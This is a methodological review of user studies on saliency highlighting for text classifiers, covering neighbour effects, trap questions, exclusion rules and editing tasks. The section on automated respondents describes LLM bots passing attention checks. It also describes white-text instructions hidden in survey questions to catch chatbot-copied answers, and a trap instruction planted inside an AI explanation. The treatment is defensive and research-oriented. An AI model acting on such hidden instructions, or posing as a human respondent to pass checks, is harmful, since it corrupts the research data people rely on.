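Jacovi and colleagues claim that the neighbour's influence depends on the rated word's score. To support this, they compare words with scores of 0.25 and 0.75 across all neighbour differences from −1 to 1. But both kinds of word can occur only when the difference is between −0.25 and 0.25, a quarter of that range. With random scores, they also plot a gap between the two kinds of word of roughly 5 to 6.5 units on the hidden scale. That is much larger than any neighbour effect in the experiment, so it must include the effect of the word's own colour. A significant gap therefore shows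 mainly that redder words get higher ratings. To support the claim, the gap would have to change significantly as the neighbour's score changes.

### Assimilation and contrast in the two experiments

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same chunk | assimilation (F = 0.51, p = 0.038) | no effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.49) |
| Right, same chunk | no effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.58) | assimilation and contrast (F = 1.09, p = 0.01) |
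| Left, outside a chunk | contrast (F = 1.50, p = 0.002) | no effect (F = 0.00, p = 0.37) |
| Right, outside a chunk | contrast (F = 0.47, p = 0.049) | not significant (F = 0.20, p = 0.06) |

With random scores, a deep red "New" raises the rating of "York" if "York" has a score between about 0.25 and 0.75. A deep red "since" lowers that rating. With SHAP scores, only a word's right neighbour in the same chunk had a significant effect on its rating, so the colour of "York" would affect the rating of "New". For these scores, Jacovi and colleagues found assimilation for words with low scores and contrast for words with medium ones.

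The SHAP experiment confirms their general findings only loosely. They conclude that it does confirm them, since left and right neighbours again had different effects and chunks again mattered. But all three surfaces that were significant with random scores were not significant with SHAP scores, and the only surface that was significant with SHAP scores had been flat with random scores. If the second experiment had been a replication with fixed predictions, every prediction about a particular kind of neighbour would have failed.

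The p-values are also weak given that there were eight tests. A common correction would require p < 0.006, and only the contrast from unrelated left neighbours meets that. Assimilation from left neighbours in a chunk, the most intuitive effect, has a p-value of 0.038, which rises to 0.082 when the researchers replace φ² with another measure of how strongly words belong together. They chose φ² and the 87.5% threshold partly because no other combination explained the ratings better. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it makes p-values from the same ratings somewhat too low.

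The researchers directly compared the surfaces for left neighbours inside and outside a chunk, and found regions where the two differed significantly. This is better evidence for the chunk effect than a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other, which wouldn't show that the two differ. However, the researchers tested many points on each surface, so some regions could be significant by chance.

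With random scores, the effects are about as small as the biases in the 2022 study. The contour lines for left neighbours in a chunk run from 4.5 to 5.5 on the hidden scale, so going from the least to the most favourable neighbour has about the same effect as adding 0.1 to the word's own score. For unrelated neighbours, the lines span 0.6 units on the left and 0.3 on the right.

The surface for right neighbours in a chunk with SHAP scores is probably the least reliable of the significant ones, although its lines span 2.5 units, which would be a large bias. If the percentile refers to the word pairs in the study, at most one pair in eight is a chunk. SHAP scores are also the same for every participant, so "Air" in "Air Force" always has the same colour and the same neighbour. If people consider a few such words important for other reasons, their opinions can look like an effect of the neighbour.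 Random scores avoid this problem because each participant sees the phrase in different colours.

The researchers suspect that the patterns differ because SHAP scores depend on each other. They could test this by showing new participants the same SHAP scores in shuffled order. The sentences would keep their mix of pale and strong colours, but adjacent scores would no longer be related. If the effect of right neighbours disappeared, it probably came from the relationship between adjacent scores, or between scores and particular words.

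### One phrase or two separate words

The proposed explanation comes from Förster, Liberman and Kuschel (2008), in *The Effect of Global Versus Local Processing Styles on Assimilation Versus Contrast*. They argue that when people include a piece of information in the same category as the thing they are judging, their judgement moves towards that information, and when they exclude it, their judgement moves away. People who look at the overall structure ("global processing") tend to include it, while those who look at details ("local processing") tend to exclude it.

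Jacovi and colleagues suggest that readers process a familiar phrase as a whole. Readers who see "New York" as one name let the red of "New" influence their rating of "York". They see "York" and "since" as separate items, so they judge "York" against the colour of "since".

This theory fits the effect of left neighbours in the random-score experiment, but it doesn't explain why "New" should affect ratings of "York" and not the other way round, since the two words form the same phrase whichever one a participant rates. Reading direction might explain it, because people read "New" first, but then the SHAP experiment should not have found its only significant effect for right neighbours.

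Research outside this field has also cast doubt on the theory. In *Many Labs 5*, IJzerman, Ropovik and colleagues (2020) repeated the first of the original experiments at several universities, and participants' judgements did not follow the original pattern. This result does not rule out assimilation between coloured words, which is a different task, but it makes the theory a weak reason to believe that such assimilation occurs.

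Researchers could test the explanation by changing how people process what they see. A common method uses large letters made up of small ones, such as an F built from many Hs. Repeatedly identifying the large letter is supposed to shift participants to global processing, and identifying the small letters to local processing. If participants then rated highlighted words, those in the global group should show more assimilation. A null result would be hard to interpret, though, because the method may not work. *Does Global and Local Vision Have an Impact on Creative and Analytic Thought?* reports two failed attempts to replicate a related claim, that such tasks affect creative and analytical thinking.

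A simpler test would have participants rate "hockey" in "they played ice hockey" and "they played good hockey", with the same background colours in both. If a deep red background on the preceding word raises the rating of "hockey" when that word is "ice" but not when it is "good", the effect must depend on "ice hockey" being a phrase.

Contrast may also have a visual explanation, because the same pink may look paler next to a deep red. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), which deals with heatmaps over images, cites earlier research on maps showing that the spatial arrangement of values affects how people read a heatmap. Researchers could test this by replacing each word with a row of x's of the same length and asking people how red it is. Any contrast that remained would not depend on language. But a purely visual effect would be the same for "ice hockey" and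 "good hockey", so it cannot explain why chunks would turn contrast into assimilation.

Contrast between neighbouring words may also explain why saliency rank mattered in short reviews but not in the longer sentences with random scores. If people mostly compare a word with the ones next to it, its rank reflects those comparisons well in a four-word review but poorly in a 20-word sentence.

### Which earlier effects recurred

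The experiments also repeated most of the 2022 analysis on new text. The table shows the SHAP results alongside the random-score p-values from the comparison with German.

| Factor | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Display index | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Grammatical role | < 0.0001 | unclear |
| Capitalization | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| Saliency rank | 0.12 | 0.002 |
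| Word position | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Sentence length | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Word frequency | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The effect of capitalization did not recur with SHAP scores (F = 0.35, p = 0.71), although Jacovi and colleagues write that it did. Their claim that the effect of grammatical role recurred is also doubtful, because two rows of the SHAP table appear to contain the wrong numbers. The row for grammatical role gives 34.59 effective degrees of freedom out of a possible 36. Grammatical role is a set of categories, so its degrees of freedom should be a whole number, as they are in the random-score experiment. The SHAP experiment had 36 participants, so the numbers in this row probably describe how much participants differed in their responses to colour. The row that should contain those numbers instead repeats the exact values from the random-score experiment, which had 64 participants. The published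 p-value of less than 0.0001 therefore probably does not apply to grammatical role. Only word length and display index clearly had an effect in both experiments.

Sentence length may have had no effect here because the sentences were longer. If people hold back high ratings when they see a wide range of colours, length should matter less once nearly the full range is visible. For *n* random scores, the average gap between the highest and the lowest is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which rises only from 0.88 to 0.94 between 15 and 30 words. The simpler explanation, based on each word's share of the text, also predicts a weaker effect here, so the result does not favour either one.

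### Scoring phrases instead of words

Jacovi and colleagues question whether displays should keep showing importance word by word. The alternative is to give "New York" one score and one coloured box. Participants could then no longer misjudge the importance of "York" because of "New", since the two words would not have separate scores.

There is a good reason for phrase scores that has nothing to do with misreading, which is that word scores can be confusing when words work together. Suppose a sentiment model's output is 0 for an empty text, −0.2 for "not", −1 for "bad" and 0.5 for "not bad". SHAP averages over the two orders in which the words can appear:

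$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \frac{-0.2 + 1.5}{2} = 0.65, \qquad \phi_{\text{bad}} = \frac{-1 + 0.7}{2} = -0.15$$

The scores for "not" and "bad" correctly add up to 0.5, but a viewer sees a strongly positive "not" and a slightly negative "bad". A single score of 0.5 for "not bad" is easier to understand.

Researchers have developed several methods for scoring phrases, but have mostly tested properties other than how people read them. The method in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), one of those Jacovi and colleagues point to, did better on automatic tests than the word-level methods it builds on. It also did better when it could group words that aren't adjacent. Such groups may be more faithful, but a single coloured box cannot show them.

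Phrase scores also tend to agree better than word scores with people's judgements of what matters. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the correlation between a model's scores and one annotator's was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The researchers did the annotation themselves, and they warn that phrase labels are difficult to interpret. They also noticed that the method itself gave extra importance to words next to an important word in the same phrase, probably because deleting single words leaves ungrammatical text. Some of the "leakage" between neighbours can therefore come from the scores rather than from how people read the colours.

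*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared scores for single words with scores for interacting phrases. The phrase scores agreed more with human annotations but did worse on comprehensiveness, a version of the deletion test for faithfulness, so better agreement with people may come with lower faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes the advantages of phrases on automatic measures as a sign that people would find them easier to understand, but leaves a study with human participants to future work.

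In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), nine crowd workers guessed a model's predictions for 100 film reviews from the highest-scoring words or phrases. A phrase such as "waste of time" may make guessing easier than "waste" alone because it contains more of the review. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), participants ranked explanations by how much each one helped them trust the model. Neither task shows whether people correctly judge the strength of a phrase's colour.

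Putting a whole phrase in one coloured box could make some biases worse. If people respond to the size of the coloured area, a box around "Federal Communications Commission" will attract more attention than any single word. Adjacent phrases could still influence each other through contrast. A phrase score also hides which word mattered. Someone checking a hiring model would want to know whether "female engineer" scored high because of "female" or "engineer".

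The neighbour study alone is not a strong argument for switching from one box per word to one box per phrase, because the effect with the best evidence is contrast from unrelated words, and merging phrases would leave much of that contrast in place. Before changing the format, researchers should show the same sentences with word boxes to some participants and phrase boxes to others, and ask both groups how important the whole phrase was. A third version could keep the word colours and draw a thin outline around each phrase, so that participants see both the phrase and its parts.

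## Trap questions and what they catch

The neighbour effects and most other biases in the word ratings are smaller than the random error in a single answer, so careless participants could easily obscure them. Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. therefore placed three trap questions among the 150 sentences. The traps probably removed most people who clicked without reading, but they cannot show whether someone who reads the question also looks at the colours. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) put a trap inside the explanation. Most participants missed it, and the researchers concluded that the trap was at fault.

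### Who failed the traps

Schuff and colleagues put the traps at random positions in the last two thirds of the experiment, roughly between the 51st and the 150th sentence. They wanted to catch people who click through just to get paid, and people who start carefully but lose concentration. In the English study, one of 51 workers failed all three traps, and the other 50 passed every one. The researchers discarded the answers of the worker who failed and recruited a replacement. They don't mention any failures in the German study or in the comparison with bar charts.

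Jacovi and colleagues copied the arrangement and kept only workers who answered all three trap questions correctly. All the workers had met the entry requirements of 5,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate, yet 12 of the 76 who saw random scores failed (15.8%), compared with none of the 36 who saw SHAP scores. The researchers paid even the workers who failed in full, which seems fair because a careful person can also get one trap question wrong.

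The gap between 12 failures and none is unlikely to be chance. If failing had nothing to do with which experiment a worker joined, all 12 would fall in the larger group only about 0.7% of the time. The researchers do not explain the difference. Meaningless random colours might make people give up, but the English study also used them and lost only one worker. More likely, the two experiments attracted somewhat different people, which is another reason not to read too much into their different neighbour effects.

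It would also help to know how many traps each of the 12 workers failed. If all 76 workers were careful and had a 5.6% chance of failing each trap, we would expect about 12 to fail at least one and fewer than one to fail two or more. If the 12 workers had each failed all three, they would almost certainly not have been reading.

Random placement can also leave no traps near the end. Someone who stops reading after the 120th sentence has about a one-in-three chance of meeting no more traps. The researchers could have prevented this by always placing one trap among the last ten sentences.

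### How many random clickers get through

The number of random clickers who survive depends on how many answers a trap accepts and on the exclusion rule. Suppose a trap appears on the usual screen with seven buttons and accepts only one of them. The chances that a random clicker passes all three traps, and at least one, are:

$$\left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.3\%, \qquad 1 - \left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^3 \approx 37\%$$

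Requiring three correct answers removes nearly every random clicker, while excluding only people who fail all three keeps more than a third of them. If each trap accepted two of the seven buttons, such as 1 and 2, these rules would keep 2.3% and 64% of random clickers, respectively.

The choice of rule made no difference in the English study, because nobody failed just one or two traps. Jacovi and colleagues used the strict rule, so hardly any random clickers can be left in their data. The next table shows how each rule affects other kinds of participant, again assuming one correct button per trap.

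| Participant | Passes all three | Passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 0.3% | 37% |
| Picks one button at random and always presses it, when all traps have the same answer | 14% | 14% |
| Reads 80% of the screens and clicks at random on the rest | 57% | 99.5% |
| Reads 95% of the screens and clicks at random on the rest | 88% | over 99.9% |

Three traps therefore reliably catch people who never read but often miss those who read most of the time. More than half of those who skip every fifth screen would pass under the strict rule, while about one in eight of those who skip only every twentieth would fail. More traps would separate these two groups better but interrupt the task more often. Giving the three traps different correct answers would take no extra effort and would prevent anyone from passing by always pressing the same button.

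### Reading the question without using the colours

Participants who rate every word by its meaning and ignore the highlighting can pass any trap that depends only on reading the text. They aren't careless in the usual sense, but researchers can't learn from their ratings how people read colours.

A trap could instead use the colours, for example by showing a full stop in pure red among white words and accepting only ratings of 5 or more. But this would exclude the participant who gave a red full stop a 3 because they doubted that punctuation could matter. Schuff and colleagues wanted to study this kind of answer, and excluding it would make people look better at reading highlighting than they are. Asking which word has the strongest colour would be safer, because the question has a right answer and tests whether people look at the display without telling them what to conclude from it.

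Careless answers mostly make biases look smaller. Random clickers' ratings don't depend on colour or word length, so if a tenth of the participants click at random, the average effect of every factor shrinks by about a tenth. Random clicking therefore can't explain why longer words get higher ratings. Participants who glance at the screen for only a second could explain some of this effect, because a large red box may catch their eye more easily than a small one. Trap questions that these participants can pass would not remove that part of the effect.

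### Ratings removed for time or word length

Schuff and colleagues also removed individual ratings from people who had passed the traps. In the English study, they excluded answers that took 60 seconds or more and answers about very long words, which together made up only 0.8% of the data. They used both filters again in the comparison with bar charts, but only the time filter in the German study.

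The filter for slow answers makes sense because someone who takes a minute to rate one word has probably been doing something else. Some of these answers may still be good, but there were so few that removing them hardly matters. The filter for long words, which is unrelated to attention, removes eight ratings that would have determined the far end of the word length curve almost by themselves.

The 2023 paper contradicts this account. Jacovi and colleagues write that they followed the earlier study and excluded ratings completed in "less than a minute (implausibly fast completion)", and Schuff repeats the sentence in his dissertation. It cannot be literally true, because participants who spent at least a minute on each of 150 words would have needed at least two and a half hours. In the English study, more than 99% of ratings took less than a minute, yet the 2023 filters for time and word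 length together removed only 1.8% of the ratings. The researchers almost certainly removed the slow ratings again and mistakenly wrote that they had removed the fast ones.

If trap questions were the only check, none of these studies filtered out fast answers. A participant who rated a word in half a second would have stayed in the data as long as they passed the traps, and the 2022 study's analysis would have given that answer the same weight as one that took ten seconds.

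The number of ratings in the 2023 paper is also inconsistent. The 64 remaining workers gave 9,600 ratings. The researchers removed 1.8% for time and word length, and another 11.7% for words at the start or end of a sentence. This should leave about 8,300 ratings, but they report 9,489. The 11.7% is believable because the first and last words make up about that share of a 17-word sentence, so the mistake may be in the total. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the findings much, but anyone repeating the analysis would have to work out from the published data and code which ratings it included.

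### A trap inside the explanation

Spillner and colleagues, at the University of Bremen, asked online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to offer extra help to those who needed it most. The cases came from real data on Portuguese students and included grades, credits, family background, tuition payments and debts. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15.

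One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as green and red highlighting in the data table, a bar chart, or text that ChatGPT wrote from the importance scores. Because these were facts in a table rather than words in a sentence, the results apply to text classifiers only by analogy.

The study ran in two rounds, which complicates comparisons between the formats. The groups with highlighting and with no explanation took part in the first round, for which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and calculated explanations to fit them. The groups with bar charts and texts took part in the second, which used a real classifier and SHAP scores. The researchers added attention checks only in the second round, so nobody who saw highlighting was given the hidden trap.

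| Explanation | Round | Participants analysed | Time for the final choice, relative to no explanation | 95% confidence interval | Hidden trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 72 | 1.0 | – | no |
| Highlighting | 1 | 74 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 | no |
| Bar chart | 2 | 63 | 3.2 | 2.1 to 4.9 | yes |
| Text | 2 | 74 | 4.0 | 2.7 to 5.9 | yes |

An ordinary check in the final questionnaire was labelled as a test and told people which answer to pick. Of the 150 participants in the second round, 8.7% failed it, and the researchers excluded them. The hidden trap was an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the wrong answer for that student, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of those who had passed the ordinary check, 87% failed this one. The paper does not break this figure down by format, so we can't tell whether people were more likely to find the instruction with a text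 or with a bar chart.

The ordinary check may have made the bar chart group look more diligent than it was. Each format started with 75 people, but the analysis includes 74 who saw texts and only 63 who saw bar charts. If the 13 missing people were removed for failing the check, 12 of the 13 failures came from the bar chart group. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. People who struggled with the bar charts may have become careless by the end and failed the check as a result.

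### Why the researchers blamed the trap

Participants made their final choice in less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases, so Spillner and colleagues at first thought that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously. But no group of suspiciously fast participants stood out, and fast answers were about as accurate as slow ones.

| Time taken for the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
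|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Participants were also about as accurate as people who did the task in an earlier in-person lab study, where a little less than 70% of answers were correct. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it (p < 0.001). The researchers concluded that participants had made a real effort and learned something useful from the suggestions and explanations, even though they missed the trap.

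The accuracy figures support only part of this. Someone who copied every suggestion without reading any explanation would have been right 73% of the time, slightly more often than the participants. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that people took the suggestions into account, but not that they used the explanations. Fast and slow answers are also difficult to compare, because people take longer over hard cases. Reading the explanations could have helped with those cases even if the slow answers were no more accurate than the fast ones.

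The trap's position is better evidence that it was badly designed. It appeared with the easiest of the 15 students. Everyone who saw it had already made the correct first choice and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to study the explanation. Across the experiment, participants spent 54% as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Failing the trap shows that someone skipped an explanation they didn't need, which doesn't mean they weren't taking the task seriously. Spillner and colleagues describe the trap as "in retrospect, too well hidden".

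Its wording may also have been a problem. Participants believed they were deciding which students would get help, then came across an instruction in an AI's explanation to give a wrong answer. Some may have read it, taken it for a malfunction and ignored it, which is arguably the right response in an experiment about whether people can resist bad advice from an AI. The researchers could have avoided this by asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything strange in the explanations.

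Even so, the trap provides evidence that most people skimmed the texts. The published example of a text explanation has about 270 words, which take more than a minute to read at four words a second, a typical speed for silent reading. In the reference case of the analysis, the final choice took about 4 seconds without an explanation, and four times as long is only about 16 seconds.

The explanations influenced participants despite the skimming. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its suggestion 42.9% of the time. Texts and bar charts made switching significantly more common, while highlighting had no significant effect. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts as with no explanation, which in the reference case means the probability rose from about 36% to 74%. Spillner and colleagues describe this as people being 4.9 times as likely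 to switch, which treats odds as probabilities. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is very wide, from 1.2 to 20.7.

Participants followed the AI somewhat more often when it was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%). But people with no experience of AI who saw texts followed it 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The texts apparently persuaded them without helping them recognise mistakes. A check that only measures reading time would count these people among the most attentive in the study.

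The researchers could test whether people read explanations when it matters by putting a trap in a case where the AI disagrees with the participant's first choice. They could also ask a simple question after a few of the cases, such as which fact influenced the AI most. But participants who expect such questions would probably read more carefully than normal users, so the questions would have to come near the end.

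### Kinds of checks and where to put them

The polling company Morning Consult distinguishes three common kinds of attention check in surveys. A directed choice states which answer to pick. A trap question, in the company's narrower sense, gives no instruction but has only one reasonable answer. A consistency check tests whether answers contradict each other. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026), which models inattentive survey respondents, describes published surveys that used such items, including an instruction to mark "strongly agree" and a question asking whether people agreed with the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey".

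A harder kind of trap question hides an instruction in a long block of text above an ordinary question. People who skip the text answer the question as usual and fail. The Bremen trap is a version of this. Both kinds may catch experienced readers who skip instructions that look unnecessary but still answer the other questions carefully.

Morning Consult compared attention checks in a survey of 10,000 US adults. The survey included an experiment whose treatment should affect only people who read it. With a good check, the treatment should have a large effect on those who pass and almost none on those who fail. An instruction to choose a particular answer, placed inside a grid of questions, did best by this standard. The three best checks were of different types, so the details of a check may matter more than its type.

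Researchers could evaluate the traps in the word-rating studies in the same way, with colour as the treatment. People who read the screens should give much higher ratings to deep red words than to white ones. Jacovi and colleagues could test whether the 12 workers they excluded responded less to colour than the 64 they kept. If the excluded workers' ratings followed the colours as closely as the others' did, the traps removed people who were paying attention.

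A check's position also matters, because the check can change how people answer later questions. In the two online experiments in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, participants solved problems that reward careful thinking either before or after a check with a hidden instruction. Those who saw the check first did better, apparently because they had learned to look out for tricks.

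Noticing a trap may also affect how participants rate words. They might study the next sentences more closely, or start to wonder whether the colours are also a trick. Schuff and colleagues placed no traps in the first third of the experiment, so traps could not have affected the first 50 or so ratings. English ratings rose steadily from the start, so traps cannot be the main cause of that trend. Because the traps appeared at random positions, comparing each person's ratings before and after their first trap could reveal a smaller effect.

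### Who is left after the exclusions

Excluding people who fail an attention check can distort a study's results. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) treats a check as an imperfect measurement of attention. Some attentive people fail and some inattentive people pass, so those who pass may not be typical of attentive people. The resulting bias can be large and can go in either direction.

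Suppose half of the attentive participants study each colour slowly and have no word length bias, while the other half work quickly and have a bias of 1 unit. The true average bias among attentive participants is then 0.5. If 95% of the slow workers and 70% of the quick ones pass the traps, the average among those who pass is 0.42. If the pass rates are swapped, it is 0.58.

Excluding 12 of 76 workers could change the weaker neighbour effects, though excluding one of 51, as in the English study, can hardly matter. If the Bremen researchers had excluded everyone who failed the hidden trap, they would have kept only about 18 people from the second round. Those 18 would have been unusual at least in reading an explanation in detail when the AI had only confirmed what they already thought, so researchers could learn little about ordinary users from their answers.

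A simple precaution is to publish the results both with and without the excluded participants. If the word length effect is about the same in both, nobody needs to decide which of the 12 workers were really inattentive. Researchers should also choose the exclusion rule before they see the data, because three traps allow several possible rules, and they could otherwise pick the one that gives the clearest result.

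A comprehension check can find people who pay attention but have misunderstood the task. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) described a fictional product, asked participants on the same page what it was, and gave them two tries. A highlighting study could similarly ask whether a stronger red means more or less importance. It would have to ask everyone before the first rating, and ideally let people who answer wrongly reread the instructions instead of excluding them.

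### Automated respondents

Trap questions can screen out inattentive people only if a wrong answer indicates inattention and a right answer requires a person to read the question. Language models have weakened the second assumption. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), a 2025 study by Westwood found that a fairly simple automated respondent could pass 99.8% of standard attention checks and systematically distort survey results. Höhne and colleagues reported in the same year that programs connected to language models could handle many question formats, including open questions, basic attention checks and some of the puzzles websites use to block bots.

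These findings show what such programs can do, but they don't measure how many survey participants are programs. Schuff and colleagues collected their 2022 ratings before chatbots became widely available, so the findings don't cast doubt on those ratings. Anyone repeating the experiment today, though, could not treat three correct answers to trap questions as evidence that a person had done the rating. A 95% approval rate would not help much either, because a program that gives sensible answers can earn approvals too. Real people may also give some of the questions to a chatbot, which no identity check would detect.

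*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* added an instruction in small white text to each open question. Readers would normally overlook it, but anyone who copied the question into a chatbot would copy the instruction too, and the answer might then mention a product that does not exist. The study also listed this product as an option in a question about which AI tools people had used. The hidden text works only for written answers, so it could not protect a rating from 1 to 7. The word-rating studies took written answers only in an optional comment field.

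A visual test may suit highlighting studies better. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) presents a visual task that is easy for people but should be hard for software. In an online survey of managers, 181 of 182 solved it. In a supervised session with 39 students, the test did not significantly change how long the survey took, but only 12 students were in the group without it, so the comparison could have missed a moderate delay. Visual tests exclude people who cannot see the images, which is a serious drawback in most surveys but less so here, since participants have to see the colours anyway. The tests may become less effective as software gets better at interpreting images.

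For the most important experiments, researchers could invite participants to a lab, as the Bremen group did for its preliminary study. Lab studies are slow and expensive, but even 30 supervised participants would help show whether online ratings follow the same pattern.

Automated respondents could do particular damage in a study of highlighting. A program that reads the text of the page but not the colours would have to rate each word by its meaning, giving "horrible" a high rating and a full stop a low one, whatever their highlighting. Its answers would look just like those of a person who projects their own opinion onto the model, so a few such respondents could make this bias seem much stronger than it is. A program that reads the exact colour values from the page's code could instead rate every word in proportion to its score, making human readers seem more accurate than they are. Both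 programs could pass the trap questions. Highlighting words according to random scores would reveal the program that ignores colours, because its ratings would be unrelated to the scores, but excluding respondents for this reason would also exclude any people who ignore the colours.

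## Tests with a right answer: editing texts, guessing labels and predicting the model

An importance rating has no right answer, even when every participant is a real person who reads each screen carefully. Other experiments score people against something definite, such as what the model outputs for a new text or whether a review is really positive. These tests come closer to measuring whether highlighting helps, because they can show whether people know something true about the model. Some also include a group that sees no explanations, which can show whether people would have known it anyway. In the most detailed experiment on highlighted text, highlights often helped people change a model's answer while they were visible, but people kept little of that ability once the highlights were gone.

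### Right answers without understanding

A forward simulation test can be too easy. If red words count towards "positive" and blue words towards "negative", participants can predict the model's label by checking which colour dominates. If the model is usually right, they can also rely on their own judgement of the right label, the problem González and colleagues raised.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test that avoids both problems. Participants studied 16 excerpts from film reviews along with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new excerpts. They then studied the same 16 excerpts with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the new excerpts again. The new excerpts never had explanations. The model was right about only half of them, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. In a second test, participants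 saw a review and the model's prediction, then predicted its output after a program had changed some of the words.

One of the five explanation methods was LIME, which creates many altered copies of a text, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as importance scores. Participants saw five words with their weights shown as numbers rather than colours. Across both tests, LIME changed participants' accuracy on film reviews by only 1.0 percentage point (p = 0.83), from an average of 62.7% without explanations. When the model predicted people's income from a table of facts, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 points (p = 0.014).

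LIME may still help people with film reviews. The 95% confidence interval for its effect there runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit like the five and a half points that Alqaraawi and colleagues found with images. Only 32 students took part, all with some training in computer science or statistics, and they were spread over ten combinations of method and data. Everyone did the round without explanations first, so practice could explain some of any improvement. Practice probably explains little of the gain with tables, because the other four methods raised accuracy there by only 0.3 to 5.3 points.

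One of the film reviews shows that word scores can mislead even someone who reads them correctly. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the label became negative. LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04, on top of a starting value of 0.91, so anyone who trusted those numbers would have wrongly predicted that the label would stay positive.

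### Editing hotel reviews to change a model's answer

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) suspected that predicting a model's output was too hard a test. Someone may learn that a certain word makes a review look fake to the model without knowing how the model combines all the words. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, they therefore also asked people to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its answer, which requires knowing how only a few words affect it.

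The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants could not do well by trusting their own judgement. One model, which was 87.8% accurate, was a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word, like the toy classifier that labels Maria's review. The other, which was 89.8% accurate, was BERT, a neural network from 2018 that processes each word in the context of the others.

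The study had 173 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk in seven groups, six with 25 people and one with 23. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the model's answer, then had up to three minutes to edit the review. The model's answer and confidence updated as they edited. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay.

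Five groups saw highlighting on the training reviews, and two control groups, one for each model, did not. No group saw it on the test reviews. The control groups still learned a lot about the models, because participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review and saw how the model responded to each. The experiment therefore tests what highlighting adds when people can already learn by editing, which is a demanding standard.

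For BERT, the researchers tried LIME, integrated gradients and a linear classifier trained to reproduce BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear classifier matched BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to the linear classifier's weights. Another group saw the same highlighting and two lists, one of the 20 words the linear classifier most strongly associated with genuine reviews and one of the 20 it most strongly associated with fake reviews.

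The table shows how each group differed from its control group, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the test reviews.

| Model and source of the highlighting | Correct guesses | Answers changed, training | Answers changed, test | Drop in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, its own weights | +2.3 | +29.3 | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
| BERT, LIME | 0.0 | −0.5 | −4.4 (−12.5 to 3.7) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
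| BERT, integrated gradients | −1.2 | +8.8 | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT, linear copy | +3.4 | +17.1 | +7.3 (−0.8 to 15.4) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT, linear copy and word lists | −1.7 | +25.6 | +18.7 (10.8 to 26.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. In the control groups, 53.1% of guesses were right for the linear model and 57.1% for BERT. The lack of improvement is disappointing for the linear model, because it is very simple and its weights are perfectly faithful.

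Highlighting was much more useful for editing. When people could see the linear model's weights, they changed its answer for 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. But they could do this by rewriting the most strongly highlighted words, without remembering anything. On the test reviews, the two groups changed the answer about equally often (16.0% and 15.0%).

People who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence more on the test reviews, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but the results table gives only p < 0.1, with an interval that includes zero. The evidence that people learned something lasting from these highlights is therefore weak.

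For BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped on the test reviews. Only the group with word lists clearly did better than the control group, changing BERT's answer 31.6% of the time compared with 12.4%. The lists probably account for much of this improvement, because participants who had them lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average, compared with 14.9 for those who saw only the linear copy's highlighting, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

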